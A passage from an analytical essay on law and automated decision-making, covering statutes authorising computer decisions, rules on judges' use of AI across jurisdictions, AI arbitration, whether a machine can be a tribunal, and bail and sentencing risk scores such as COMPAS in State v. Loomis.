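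Parliament has since dealt with the problem one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises agencies that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision, and that the law must nominate someone, by title, to bear ultimate responsibility. The statute usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own, so no mental process is necessary and the person may not even know about the case.

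Brennan and colleagues count 46 such provisions by 2024, many with no safeguards. The royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a common legal framework in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records that public consultation on such a framework closed in January 2025. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which the independent MP introduced on 7 September, would create a mandatory framework. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still working on its own framework.

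### The "reserve of humanity" and a reply to it

Ponce Solé makes the fullest argument for keeping discretion with people, a principle he calls a "reserve of humanity". His paper *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* would let AI support officials but not take discretionary decisions by itself. His argument depends on how an AI system works.

An official with discretion has to consider the case in front of her, and the law forbids her to "fetter" that discretion by committing herself to an answer in advance. A rule-based program deduces its answer from instructions written beforehand, which in Ponce Solé's view fetters discretion in the same way.

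Ponce Solé thinks a statistical system, which learns patterns from past cases, fails for other reasons. It lacks the empathy an official needs to take proper account of a person's situation. It also cannot perform abduction, which means inferring an explanation from an observation, such as guessing why a lamp is off. Whichever kind of system an agency uses, he takes the affected person's right to be heard to require a human. He derives all of this from the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He accepts exceptions, but only if parliament enacts them ("no automation without representation").

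Ponce Solé presents the reserve as a legal limit, not a technical one, but two of his premises are about what AI can do. The premise about abduction is weaker now that models routinely propose explanations for program faults or sets of symptoms. Empathy is harder to assess. An AI can imitate it, as Ponce Solé says, but so can an indifferent official, whose decisions are still valid. His best argument is the right to be heard. Since a language model can read the carpenter's letter and answer every point in it, he would have to show that a machine's answer, however good, does not count as a hearing.

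Covilla replies that officials often exercise discretion without any of these faculties. A city has too many fruit sellers to inspect them all, so an official chooses which ones to inspect. He may go by a hunch, by which sellers caused trouble before, or by which shop he happened to walk past. A program can choose sellers by looking for patterns in past inspections, without understanding why fruit rots. Covilla concludes that AI may exercise discretion that rests on correlations.

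Covilla would permit automated decisions only within narrow limits. A program may choose which shop to inspect but may not impose a penalty, because a penalty can affect the owner's rights. It should not make policy choices either. When a city buys goods or services, software can use earlier contracts to suggest criteria for comparing bids, but people must decide what to buy and how much to spend. Covilla also excludes cases that require causal reasoning about particular circumstances, and he wants a human to hear any challenge to an automated decision. If a case reaches court, he thinks judges should examine an off-the-shelf system more strictly than one built for the agency's own task.

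Both scholars would therefore leave the carpenter's waiver to an official. They differ over low-stakes choices such as which shops to inspect, and there Covilla has the better case, though he is too quick to say that choosing a shop leaves its owner's rights untouched. A program that learns from past violations will tend to send inspectors back to shops they have already visited, where they will find more violations, while other shops escape attention. Each visit is a small matter, but an owner inspected every month could reasonably complain.

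Spanish law leaves room for both positions. The statute on automated administrative action does not mention discretion, so Covilla infers that agencies may automate discretionary decisions. Ponce Solé points to Spain's nonbinding Charter of Digital Rights, which reserves decisions for people unless legislation provides otherwise.

### How the boundary moves

Even when the law reserves discretion for people, someone has to decide what counts as discretion, and vague terms make that difficult. German tax law, for example, treats a home office more generously if it is the centre of the taxpayer's whole professional activity. Officially this test has one right answer, so the assessment is bound rather than discretionary. But when a violinist practises at home for six hours a day and performs in concert halls, a program can accept her claim, reject it or send it to an official. The programmers'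 choice will apply to every musician in the same position, though on paper nobody will have exercised discretion.

A bound decision can still be incorrect. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australia's age pension. The auditors estimated that the system had underpaid pensioners by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024.

Agencies can also reduce their own discretion. An authority that decides thousands of similar requests usually writes guidelines so that it treats like cases alike. In Germany, an authority that has followed its guidelines consistently may have to keep following them, because the constitution guarantees equal treatment. Sometimes only one lawful outcome is left, and lawyers say that the discretion has shrunk to zero. A program could easily produce that outcome, but someone still has to notice the unusual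 case in which the guideline should not apply. Covilla accepts some self-binding of this kind and compares an algorithm approved by a responsible official to an internal guideline. Ponce Solé considers such self-binding a fettering of discretion, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns Australian agencies of the same risk.

A software tool can remove discretion even while officials remain in place. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities, announced a new way of assessing what each person needs. Staff would still interview the person, but according to Brennan and colleagues, staff could no longer amend the support plan generated by the tool. They could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency said that the system was not automated, because trained assessors would conduct the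 assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply, rightly, that a human's involvement makes a system less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. The scheme's design would deny assessors that power, which is a different problem from officials being free to depart from a score but seldom doing so.

Legislators can go further and rewrite discretion as a set of rules. Ponce Solé mentions an agreement among Danish parties to make new legislation "digitally ready", and warns of side effects. Australia now provides the clearest example. Its Parliament passed a law on 19 August that, among many other changes to the NDIS, lets the scheme's chief executive arrange for computers to take certain decisions (NDIS, 2026). The governor-general signed it the next day. When Brennan and colleagues commented on the bill in May, they knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised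 automating discretion.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the law covers decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The last of these is close to what the *Pintarich* majority found missing. Before a computer may take such a decision, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure", in effect a decision tree, which lists circumstances in which the answer is always yes and others in which it is always no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and a case that fits none of them goes to a human. In the department's example, the computer could immediately approve a claim for a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's existing plan.

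The department describes this as automating evaluative decisions while forbidding the computer to do anything subjective. More accurately, the chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for everyone whose case fits the decision tree. Sparks and Jayaram prefer this kind of choice to case-by-case discretion. Claimants can also find out more about the process than they could about an official's private habits. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a July amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start.

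Automating simple approvals is easy to defend. Brennan and colleagues generally opposed automating discretion but would have allowed it where it clearly benefits the person affected. But the scheme also permits automatic refusals, which are harder to defend. Someone whose circumstances fall under E is refused even if she has an unusual reason that would have persuaded an official, because only cases outside the tree go to a human. She may be able to seek a review, and the chief executive can replace a wrong decision, but in both cases a person considers her reason only after the computer has refused her.

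## Judicial rulings and the use of AI in courts

Someone who thinks an agency has wrongly refused her a benefit can usually ask a court to review the refusal, whether an official or a computer made it. Once the highest court has ruled, she cannot appeal further. Partly for that reason, lawmakers and judges in many countries reserve rulings for human judges, even in the kinds of simple cases that agencies automate. They disagree about how much a judge may use a machine for the work behind a ruling.

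### What the rules forbid

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, contains one of the weaker reservations because it mainly regulates the tools. Point 8(a) of its Annex III classifies as "high-risk" any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (Iannone, 2026) explains that such systems need a risk assessment, registration in a European database, robustness tests and a way for people to oversee them. A person affected by a decision made with the help of such a system can also demand an explanation of the system's role.

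Only recital 61, part of the act's introductory explanations, deals with who decides. It says that AI can support judges but should not replace them, and that final decision-making must remain "human-driven". Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the EU moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

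In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion telling the country's courts that AI may not replace a judge in making a decision, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, may stop using it at any time and remain responsible for the ruling. The same opinion promotes AI throughout the courts' work, including for drafting documents.

Brazil's National Council of Justice also lets judges draft with generative AI. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 requires them to review the text and take full responsibility for it. Judges may choose whether to mention the AI in a ruling, but the court's own system must log its use, whereas the appeal judges in Esquel had only a stray line of text as evidence that AI had been used.

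Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings, according to the official text reproduced by the Procura generale di Perugia. Without such wording, the Esquel judges had to infer that the reservation extended to disputed evidence.

A stricter early draft of the Italian law would have allowed AI in the courts "exclusively" for organising and simplifying work and for legal research. *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (Galgani, 2026) welcomes the failure of this draft. It argues that nobody can reliably separate tasks that merely support a decision from tasks that shape it, and that a strict limit would only have led judges to hide their use of AI. Under the final version, Italy's judicial council advises judges to use AI only as support, for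 finding precedents and preparing drafts.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a Cartagena judge who had put questions about the case to ChatGPT. The judge had ruled that an insurer could not charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reasoned his way to the decision before he consulted the chatbot. The distinction makes sense, since a person who already has a view is less likely to adopt a machine's. But a judge who consulted the chatbot first could write the same ruling, and an appeal court would have to take his word for the order of events.

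Other courts exclude AI from judicial reasoning. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, India, adopted a policy that bars the state's trial judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Under guidelines in New South Wales, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons or assess evidence.

Quebec's four levels of court adopted the most detailed rules of this kind in Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which their chief judges signed on 31 August 2026. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to reason about the law, characterise facts, weigh evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft any part of the analysis. This goes further than barring AI from proposing an outcome, because even a judge who has reached her own conclusion may not ask a chatbot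 to look for mistakes in her draft. Such a check might improve the ruling.

According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), a judge may still have AI correct or translate text she has already written, but should not give it draft judgments or notes on current cases. She may also ask it for a strictly descriptive summary of testimony. The guidelines allow AI to help only with "descriptive selection", which means reporting what a witness said and in what order, and not with "normative selection", which means determining what is relevant, decisive or credible.

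That distinction is hard to apply to a real summary. Suppose a witness to a car crash testifies for a day, mostly about the driver's speed, and mentions once that a street lamp was out. A two-page summary that omits the lamp contains no explicit judgement about relevance, but a judge who relies on it may never consider whether the driver could see. The guidelines therefore require her to check the summary against her notes, the recording or the transcript. They acknowledge that checking can take up all the time the tool saved.

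The European Commission faced the same difficulty in May 2026, when it published draft guidelines on point 8(a). According to Galgani, the Commission would not treat plain speech-to-text transcription as high-risk, but would treat transcription software that also summarises or picks out the main arguments as high-risk. She quotes Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, who finds it "extremely difficult" in practice to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that can interfere in decisions.

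The Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal said in the survey in Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* that it does not approve the use of generative AI by judges or law clerks, though it has no specific rules on the subject.

The table runs roughly from the weakest restriction to the strictest. Stricter rules do not always have more legal force. Quebec's chief judges describe their detailed list as recommendations, while Italy's more permissive rule is a statute.

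| Rule | What it keeps for the judge | May AI draft the reasons? | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The final decision | Yes, under high-risk duties from December 2027 | Regulation, but the reservation is in a recital |
| China, 2022 opinion | The decision and responsibility for it | Yes | Supreme court's instruction to courts |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | The decision and review of every text | Yes | Judicial council's regulation |
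| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Every decision on law, facts, evidence and rulings | Not forbidden | Statute |
| Colombia, T-323 | The reasoning behind the decision | Only as an aid to a judge who has done the reasoning | Constitutional Court judgment |
| Quebec, 2026 guidelines | Reasoning, weighing evidence and writing the analysis | No, apart from purely descriptive passages | Recommendations |
| Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal | All work that generative AI might do | No | Stated position, without written rules |

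### How far judges already rely on AI

Many judges began using AI before they received guidance on it. Iannone cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems in 96 countries, which found that 44% already used AI for work but only 9% had received training or guidance from their institution. Use has probably grown considerably since then. In a Northwestern University survey released in March 2026, more than 60% of responding US federal judges used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Judges who like AI may have been more willing to respond, and using a tool can mean anything from searching for precedents to drafting a ruling.

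Counts of systems are also hard to interpret, because they don't show how often judges adopted a machine's answer. Brazil's National Council of Justice found 140 AI projects in the country's courts in 2023. An advisory board to the Council of Europe counted 125 software tools in its members' justice systems in 2023 and 2024, but Galgani notes that not all of them involved AI. The board's categories range from anonymizing documents to predicting case outcomes. In China, Shanghai's "206 System" checks evidence in criminal cases, and courts elsewhere use AI to find similar cases and draft documents. The most informative figure is still from Río Negro, Argentina, where judges produced about four in five administrative rulings with AI assistance.

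The public mostly learns about courts' use of AI when something goes wrong. In 2025 Henry Wingate, one of the two US federal judges whose staff had used chatbots, issued an order in a civil rights case that named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants and described allegations nobody had made. According to a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the court's public file, and the draft went out before anyone had checked it. A judge in Oklahoma also admitted to issuing invented citations. In March 2026 the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec ruling cited cases that did not exist, which led the province's courts to rush to finish their guidelines.

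These rulings came to light because the AI made mistakes that anyone could look up. If a model cites real cases and describes them correctly, a judge can adopt its whole analysis without leaving such errors behind. Current models also invent citations less often than those of 2025. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) points out that Quebec's judges have no duty to disclose that they used AI. The losing side's lawyer has to check the citations, and if they are all genuine, she has little evidence that the judge used AI.

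Judges who speak openly about using AI can draw criticism. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in a case involving Texas election law. The appeal judges were not sure he meant the case before them, but they still quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports. A judge who reads that may decide it is safer not to discuss using AI.

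### Suing, disciplining and appealing

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself in his Nevada divorce, believed that Judge Mari Parlade had left her work to a machine. She had rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked the required words "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts that Phillips said the words were there, but not all in capitals. He reasoned that a program must have searched for the exact text, since a judge who had read the motions would have noticed the words.

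Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. Judicial immunity protects American judges even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. Phillips argued that it did not apply because a ruling made wholly by AI, "without any discretionary human thought", is not a judicial act.

On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*. To decide whether judicial immunity applied, she asked whether Parlade's act was a normal judicial function, whether it took place in her chambers, whether it concerned a case before Parlade, and whether the dispute arose from dealings with Parlade in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case plainly met that test, so the court did not have to determine whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, adds that nothing in the decision supports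 the claim that she did.

Navarro decided that Phillips could not sue the judge, but did not decide whether a judge may lawfully let AI rule. Her test for immunity depends on the kind of act, regardless of the thinking behind it, whereas in the Australian tax case *Pintarich* the majority held that a decision requires a mental process. There is good reason for the difference, because if an allegation of AI use were enough to defeat immunity, any angry litigant could make one and demand to see how the judge had worked.

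Judicial immunity is premised on the losing party having another remedy. It developed in England after appeals became available, according to a history of the doctrine from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin. Until then, a losing party could seek a fine against the judge. But an appeal corrects errors in the ruling. Phillips could have argued on appeal that the motions were misread, whether by Parlade or by a program. A litigant whose only complaint is that no human judged his case would find it much harder to win an appeal.

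Canadian law shows how hard it is to overturn a judgment on the ground that the judge did not decide the case himself. In *Cojocaru*, a medical negligence case, a trial judge copied large parts of his reasons almost word for word from the plaintiffs' written submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. Appeal courts presume that a judge has done his job unless a reasonable person would conclude that he did not put his mind to the issues and decide them independently. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too confident, because the test is about whether the judge thought the case through, and an appellant would need evidence that he had not. An invented citation may provide such evidence, but well-written text will not.

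The remaining option is to discipline judges. A bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority". The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. According to the Queens Daily Eagle, Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session. The bill would address the errors that have embarrassed courts so far, but it would not forbid judges to use AI. It would not penalize a judge who removed the one invented case from an AI-written order and signed the rest without reading it.

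### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

In Europe, the argument over AI judges centres on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing "by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. The article does not say that the tribunal must be human, because its drafters had no reason to specify this.

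Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, has made the best-known case that a machine does not qualify. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, accepts that machine decisions will probably become at least as reliable as human ones in many areas. His case rests on four other points:

- A machine can imitate independence but cannot have it, because its training and programming dictate its answers.
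- It has no emotions, so it cannot feel empathy or show mercy.
- People will find it increasingly hard to check how it reached a decision, and may not know what its makers did to reduce bias.
- Judges' decisions are final. A person can challenge what a company or an agency does to her in court, but judicial decisions are "the end of the road".

Vos weakens the first point by admitting that upbringing and education shape human judges too. He replies that people understand "independent and impartial" to allow for such differences between humans, but this describes how people use the words without quite justifying that use. The point about emotion fits poorly with Article 6, which requires impartiality and does not mention compassion, and many litigants would be content with a judge who felt nothing about either side.

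Another objection to AI judges is that they may not be independent. To decide whether a tribunal is independent, the European Court of Human Rights looks at how its members are appointed, their term of office, their protection from outside pressure and whether the tribunal appears independent. Governments cannot easily remove a judge who annoys them, but whoever maintains an AI judge can retrain it between cases. Italy's justice ministry already authorises the AI systems used in ordinary courts, for now, and a government with similar control over a system that issued rulings could influence all of those rulings at once. Lawmakers might be able to answer this objection by giving an independent body control of the model, but an accurate model alone would not be enough.

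Finality, Vos's strongest reason for human judges, explains why a human should make the final decision. But it does not support his broader conclusion, because it does not rule out a machine as an independent tribunal at a lower level, where its rulings can be appealed. Vos acknowledges this difficulty, saying that if people can still appeal to a human, many will ask why machines should not take the routine decisions.

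He concludes that an AI is "probably" not a tribunal for the purposes of Article 6, but says he can see both sides. He has also withdrawn an earlier claim that people would never accept machines making the most personal decisions, because some might prefer to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute. He acknowledges that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, a ruling that a judge reached with a machine's advice might also breach Article 6. The article might then need softening to permit useful assistance.

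Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that judging "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic" and depends partly on moral and emotional response. Scottish Legal News summarises his article in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He welcomes AI as a way to manage the documents in a large fraud case, but predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human being. That may be true of a prison sentence but not of a parking fine. If public attitudes changed, this prediction would no longer support his argument, but his point about moral response would be unaffected.

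Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument, based on the duty to give reasons, that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. He thinks statistical systems cannot provide one, however accurate they are, because they produce correlations. This no longer describes what a party receives, since a language model can write pages about the particular facts of a case. Vos raises the more troubling concern that, in experiments, machines have given equally compelling reasons for deciding the same case either way. A losing party who reads a persuasive explanation therefore has no assurance that it explains why she lost. Human judges can also write reasons to fit a conclusion they have already reached, but they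 at least stake their reputations on those reasons.

The Australian constitution is clearer than Article 6 on whether a judge must be human, at least for federal courts. Section 71 places federal judicial power in courts, and section 72 provides for their justices' appointment, pay, removal for proved misbehaviour or incapacity, and retirement at 70. Only a person can reach that age in the relevant sense. Parliament therefore probably could not make a machine a federal judge, even one shown to judge better than humans, unless voters first changed the constitution in a referendum.

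### Consent and AI arbitrators

Parties who do not want to wait for a judge can agree to arbitration. They choose who decides their dispute and what procedure to follow, and courts will usually enforce the result. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, sees no reason why they should not choose a machine. He cites eBay, which by his figures resolves about 60 million disputes a year within a day or two, and he very much doubts that humans decide them.

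The American Arbitration Association and its international division, known together as the AAA-ICDR, offer the best-known AI arbitrator. It has been available since late 2025 for two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents. According to Vos, the AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator tests the reasoning and reviews the decision. Chubut's directives allow a judge to divide the work with AI in the same way, but in arbitration the parties could have agreed to do without the human. Vos attributes the use of a human reviewer to human caution and expects that some parties will eventually choose the cheapest option.

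Consent is a good justification for AI arbitration when two building companies of similar size choose a quick ruling over a slow one, but a weaker one when a tenant or shopper accepts a long contract with an arbitration clause near the end. The European Court of Human Rights considered a comparable problem in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), where the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration by a sports tribunal to compete professionally. The court treated that arbitration as compulsory, so the tribunal had to offer the guarantees of Article 6. By the same reasoning, if a company gave its customers no real alternative to an AI arbitrator, it would again matter whether a machine can be an independent and impartial tribunal.

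Point 8(a) of the EU AI Act also covers systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration and mediation. A company that offers an AI arbitrator in the EU may therefore have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, even if both parties chose to use one.

Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, thinks everyone should have a fundamental right to have other humans determine the final outcome, "at least unless they have accepted some other method of determination in advance". He leaves open whether that exception could extend to criminal cases. Extending it to them would be dangerous, because a defendant in custody who could have a machine's verdict today or a judge's in eight months would be under heavy pressure to choose the machine. The public also has an interest in how the state convicts people. Where the law reserves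 rulings for judges, as in Chubut, consent does not allow a machine to decide. Vos says that in England only legislation could remove the right to a human judge.

### A machine first and a human on appeal

The most serious proposal for courts is to let a machine decide first and a human judge hear any appeal. Vos's usual example is a personal injury claim, where well-established principles largely determine the damages. He suggests a claimant might prefer an immediate figure from an AI to a similar figure from a judge two years later, especially if she could still take the case to a human. He expects machines will eventually decide small disputes at first instance, but says people will disagree about whether every case should keep a final human appeal.

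As Vos notes, appeal courts do not overturn a decision merely because they would have reached a different one on the facts. Suppose a machine awards £18,000 for a knee injury, and the appeal judge would have awarded £22,000 but regards anything from £16,000 to £24,000 as reasonable. Under the usual approach she would dismiss the appeal, and the machine's figure would stand even though a human had reviewed it. The machine's findings about which witness to believe would be even harder to overturn, because appeal courts ordinarily defer to whoever heard the evidence. They do so on the basis that a trial judge has seen the witnesses in person, and it is not obvious that the same deference should extend to a machine.

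If an administrative or professional body decides a case first, a later hearing before a court with full power over facts and law can satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But the European Court of Human Rights held in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) that a trial court must itself be impartial. A judge in that case had sat in the trial of a man whose case he had earlier investigated, and the Court found that the possibility of an appeal did not cure the defect. If Vos is right that a machine is not an independent and impartial tribunal, the same reasoning would count against a machine trial court with human appeals. A government might avoid the problem by calling the machine stage an administrative assessment, as long as anyone dissatisfied with the result could then have a full court hearing.

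Australian law imposes a similar condition on different grounds. In *Harris v Caladine* (1991), the High Court allowed the Family Court to delegate some of its work to registrars, who are court officers without a judge's security of tenure. Judges had to remain responsible for the more important contested matters, and parties had to be entitled to a fresh review of a registrar's decision by a judge. No Australian court has extended this ruling to software. If one did, an appeal limited to the software's errors would presumably not meet the requirement of fresh review.

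An appeal judge who re-examines the evidence without deferring to the machine's answer makes a human decision, but the machine's ruling is final for anyone who doesn't appeal. The decision is then no longer reserved for humans, and people have only a right to human review, which they can lose by missing a deadline or being unable to pay a fee. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts list effective access to a human judge among their basic principles. A free and simple appeal might satisfy that principle for a dispute over £50. Relying on appeals is much harder to defend for an eviction, because a tenant who has just lost her home may have neither the money nor the time to ask for a judge, and the court would record her failure to appeal as acceptance.

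## Sentencing, bail and risk scores

Hardly anyone proposes that a machine should pass sentence and a human judge should hear only the appeal. But criminal courts were using statistical predictions about defendants long before judges had access to chatbots. Researchers can often check whether these predictions came true, so they know more about how judges use a machine's advice in this area than in most other parts of a court's work.

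### What sets punishment apart

A sentence should fit the offender as well as the offence. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down laws that made the death penalty automatic for certain murders, partly because they left no room to consider the person convicted. That ruling does not apply to ordinary prison terms, but many states have a similar principle of their own.

A sentence also expresses blame, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s. A €9,000 fine costs as much as a €9,000 tax bill, but only the fine expresses condemnation of what the person did. If condemnation has to come from someone who shares the standards the offender broke, a computer can calculate a penalty but cannot condemn anyone. A judge could pronounce the blame and let software set the length of the prison term, but this division is awkward because the length is the main way a court shows how serious it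 thinks the crime was.

Judges can show mercy too. Suppose the guidelines call for 14 months for a burglar, nobody disputes that he deserves them, and his daughter has six months to live. A judge may suspend the sentence so that he can be with her, a reason that a fixed rule might not cover. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy saw a problem with mercy itself, which is unjust if it gives an offender less punishment than justice requires and no different from justice if it gives him exactly what justice requires.

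Predicting reoffending has little to do with blame or mercy, and sometimes conflicts with them. Courts usually treat an offender's youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, but young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) relays a warning from the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that a judge who relies on the score might unknowingly punish a defendant more for being young.

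Judges may tailor their decisions to each case less than they believe. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points to evidence that judges and other experts can act like simple algorithms. In one British experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Bail is not a punishment, since the defendant has not been convicted, and in many American courts the judge may consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court or commit a new crime. Prediction therefore suits bail much better than it suits sentencing.

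### How a risk score is built

Statisticians build a risk score from the records of many past defendants. They choose an outcome, such as a new arrest, and look for facts that tended to go with it, such as earlier convictions or a young age at first arrest. They then assign each fact a number of points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use for bail, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers derived the point values from 750,000 cases, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

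*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a risk tool used in a large American city. The tool gives each defendant from 0 to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest, then converts the points into a score from 1 to 6. A score of 6 produces a recommendation to detain the defendant.

Few of these tools use modern machine learning. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and identify only one such system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They think even COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, is close to a weighted sum, but Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. The disagreement is hard to settle because the company that makes COMPAS keeps the formula secret.

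The usual measure of accuracy is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Across studies of six bail tools, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The scores therefore predict rearrest better than chance, but in many pairs they rank the defendant who was not rearrested as the higher risk.

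*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that people make several moral choices when they design and use risk scores. One is what to predict. An arrest is not the same as a crime, and someone who lives where police patrol heavily is more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. Another is where to set the threshold, since no statistic can show whether a 35% chance of rearrest should count as high.

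Designers also have to choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose 50 of every 100 defendants in one group will be rearrested, and 25 of every 100 in another. A tool labels some defendants high-risk. In both groups, it labels 60% of those who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it labels are rearrested. But in the first group it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people who would not be rearrested, or 40%, and in the second only 10 of 75, or 13%. When groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all three of the tool's rates at once.

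### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

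The prosecutor urged the judge, Scott Horne, to use the scores anyway. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed on three grounds, and Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected each of them for the state's Supreme Court:

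- He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record that went into it, and could dispute the result.
- He argued that a score derived from groups denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the matter, but thought that a judge who weighed it with other factors would know more about the individual.
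- He objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court held that this made the predictions more accurate, and that he had not shown that Horne relied on his sex.

Judges in Wisconsin may use a risk score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

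These limits are hard to apply together. Two burglars with similar records might both be bound for prison, one with a low risk score and the other with a high one. If the judge diverts only the low-scoring burglar, she has used the score as the court allows, yet the score is also the reason only one of them goes to prison.

The court required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry five cautions. The formula is secret. The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people. Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Its makers designed it for the prison service's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

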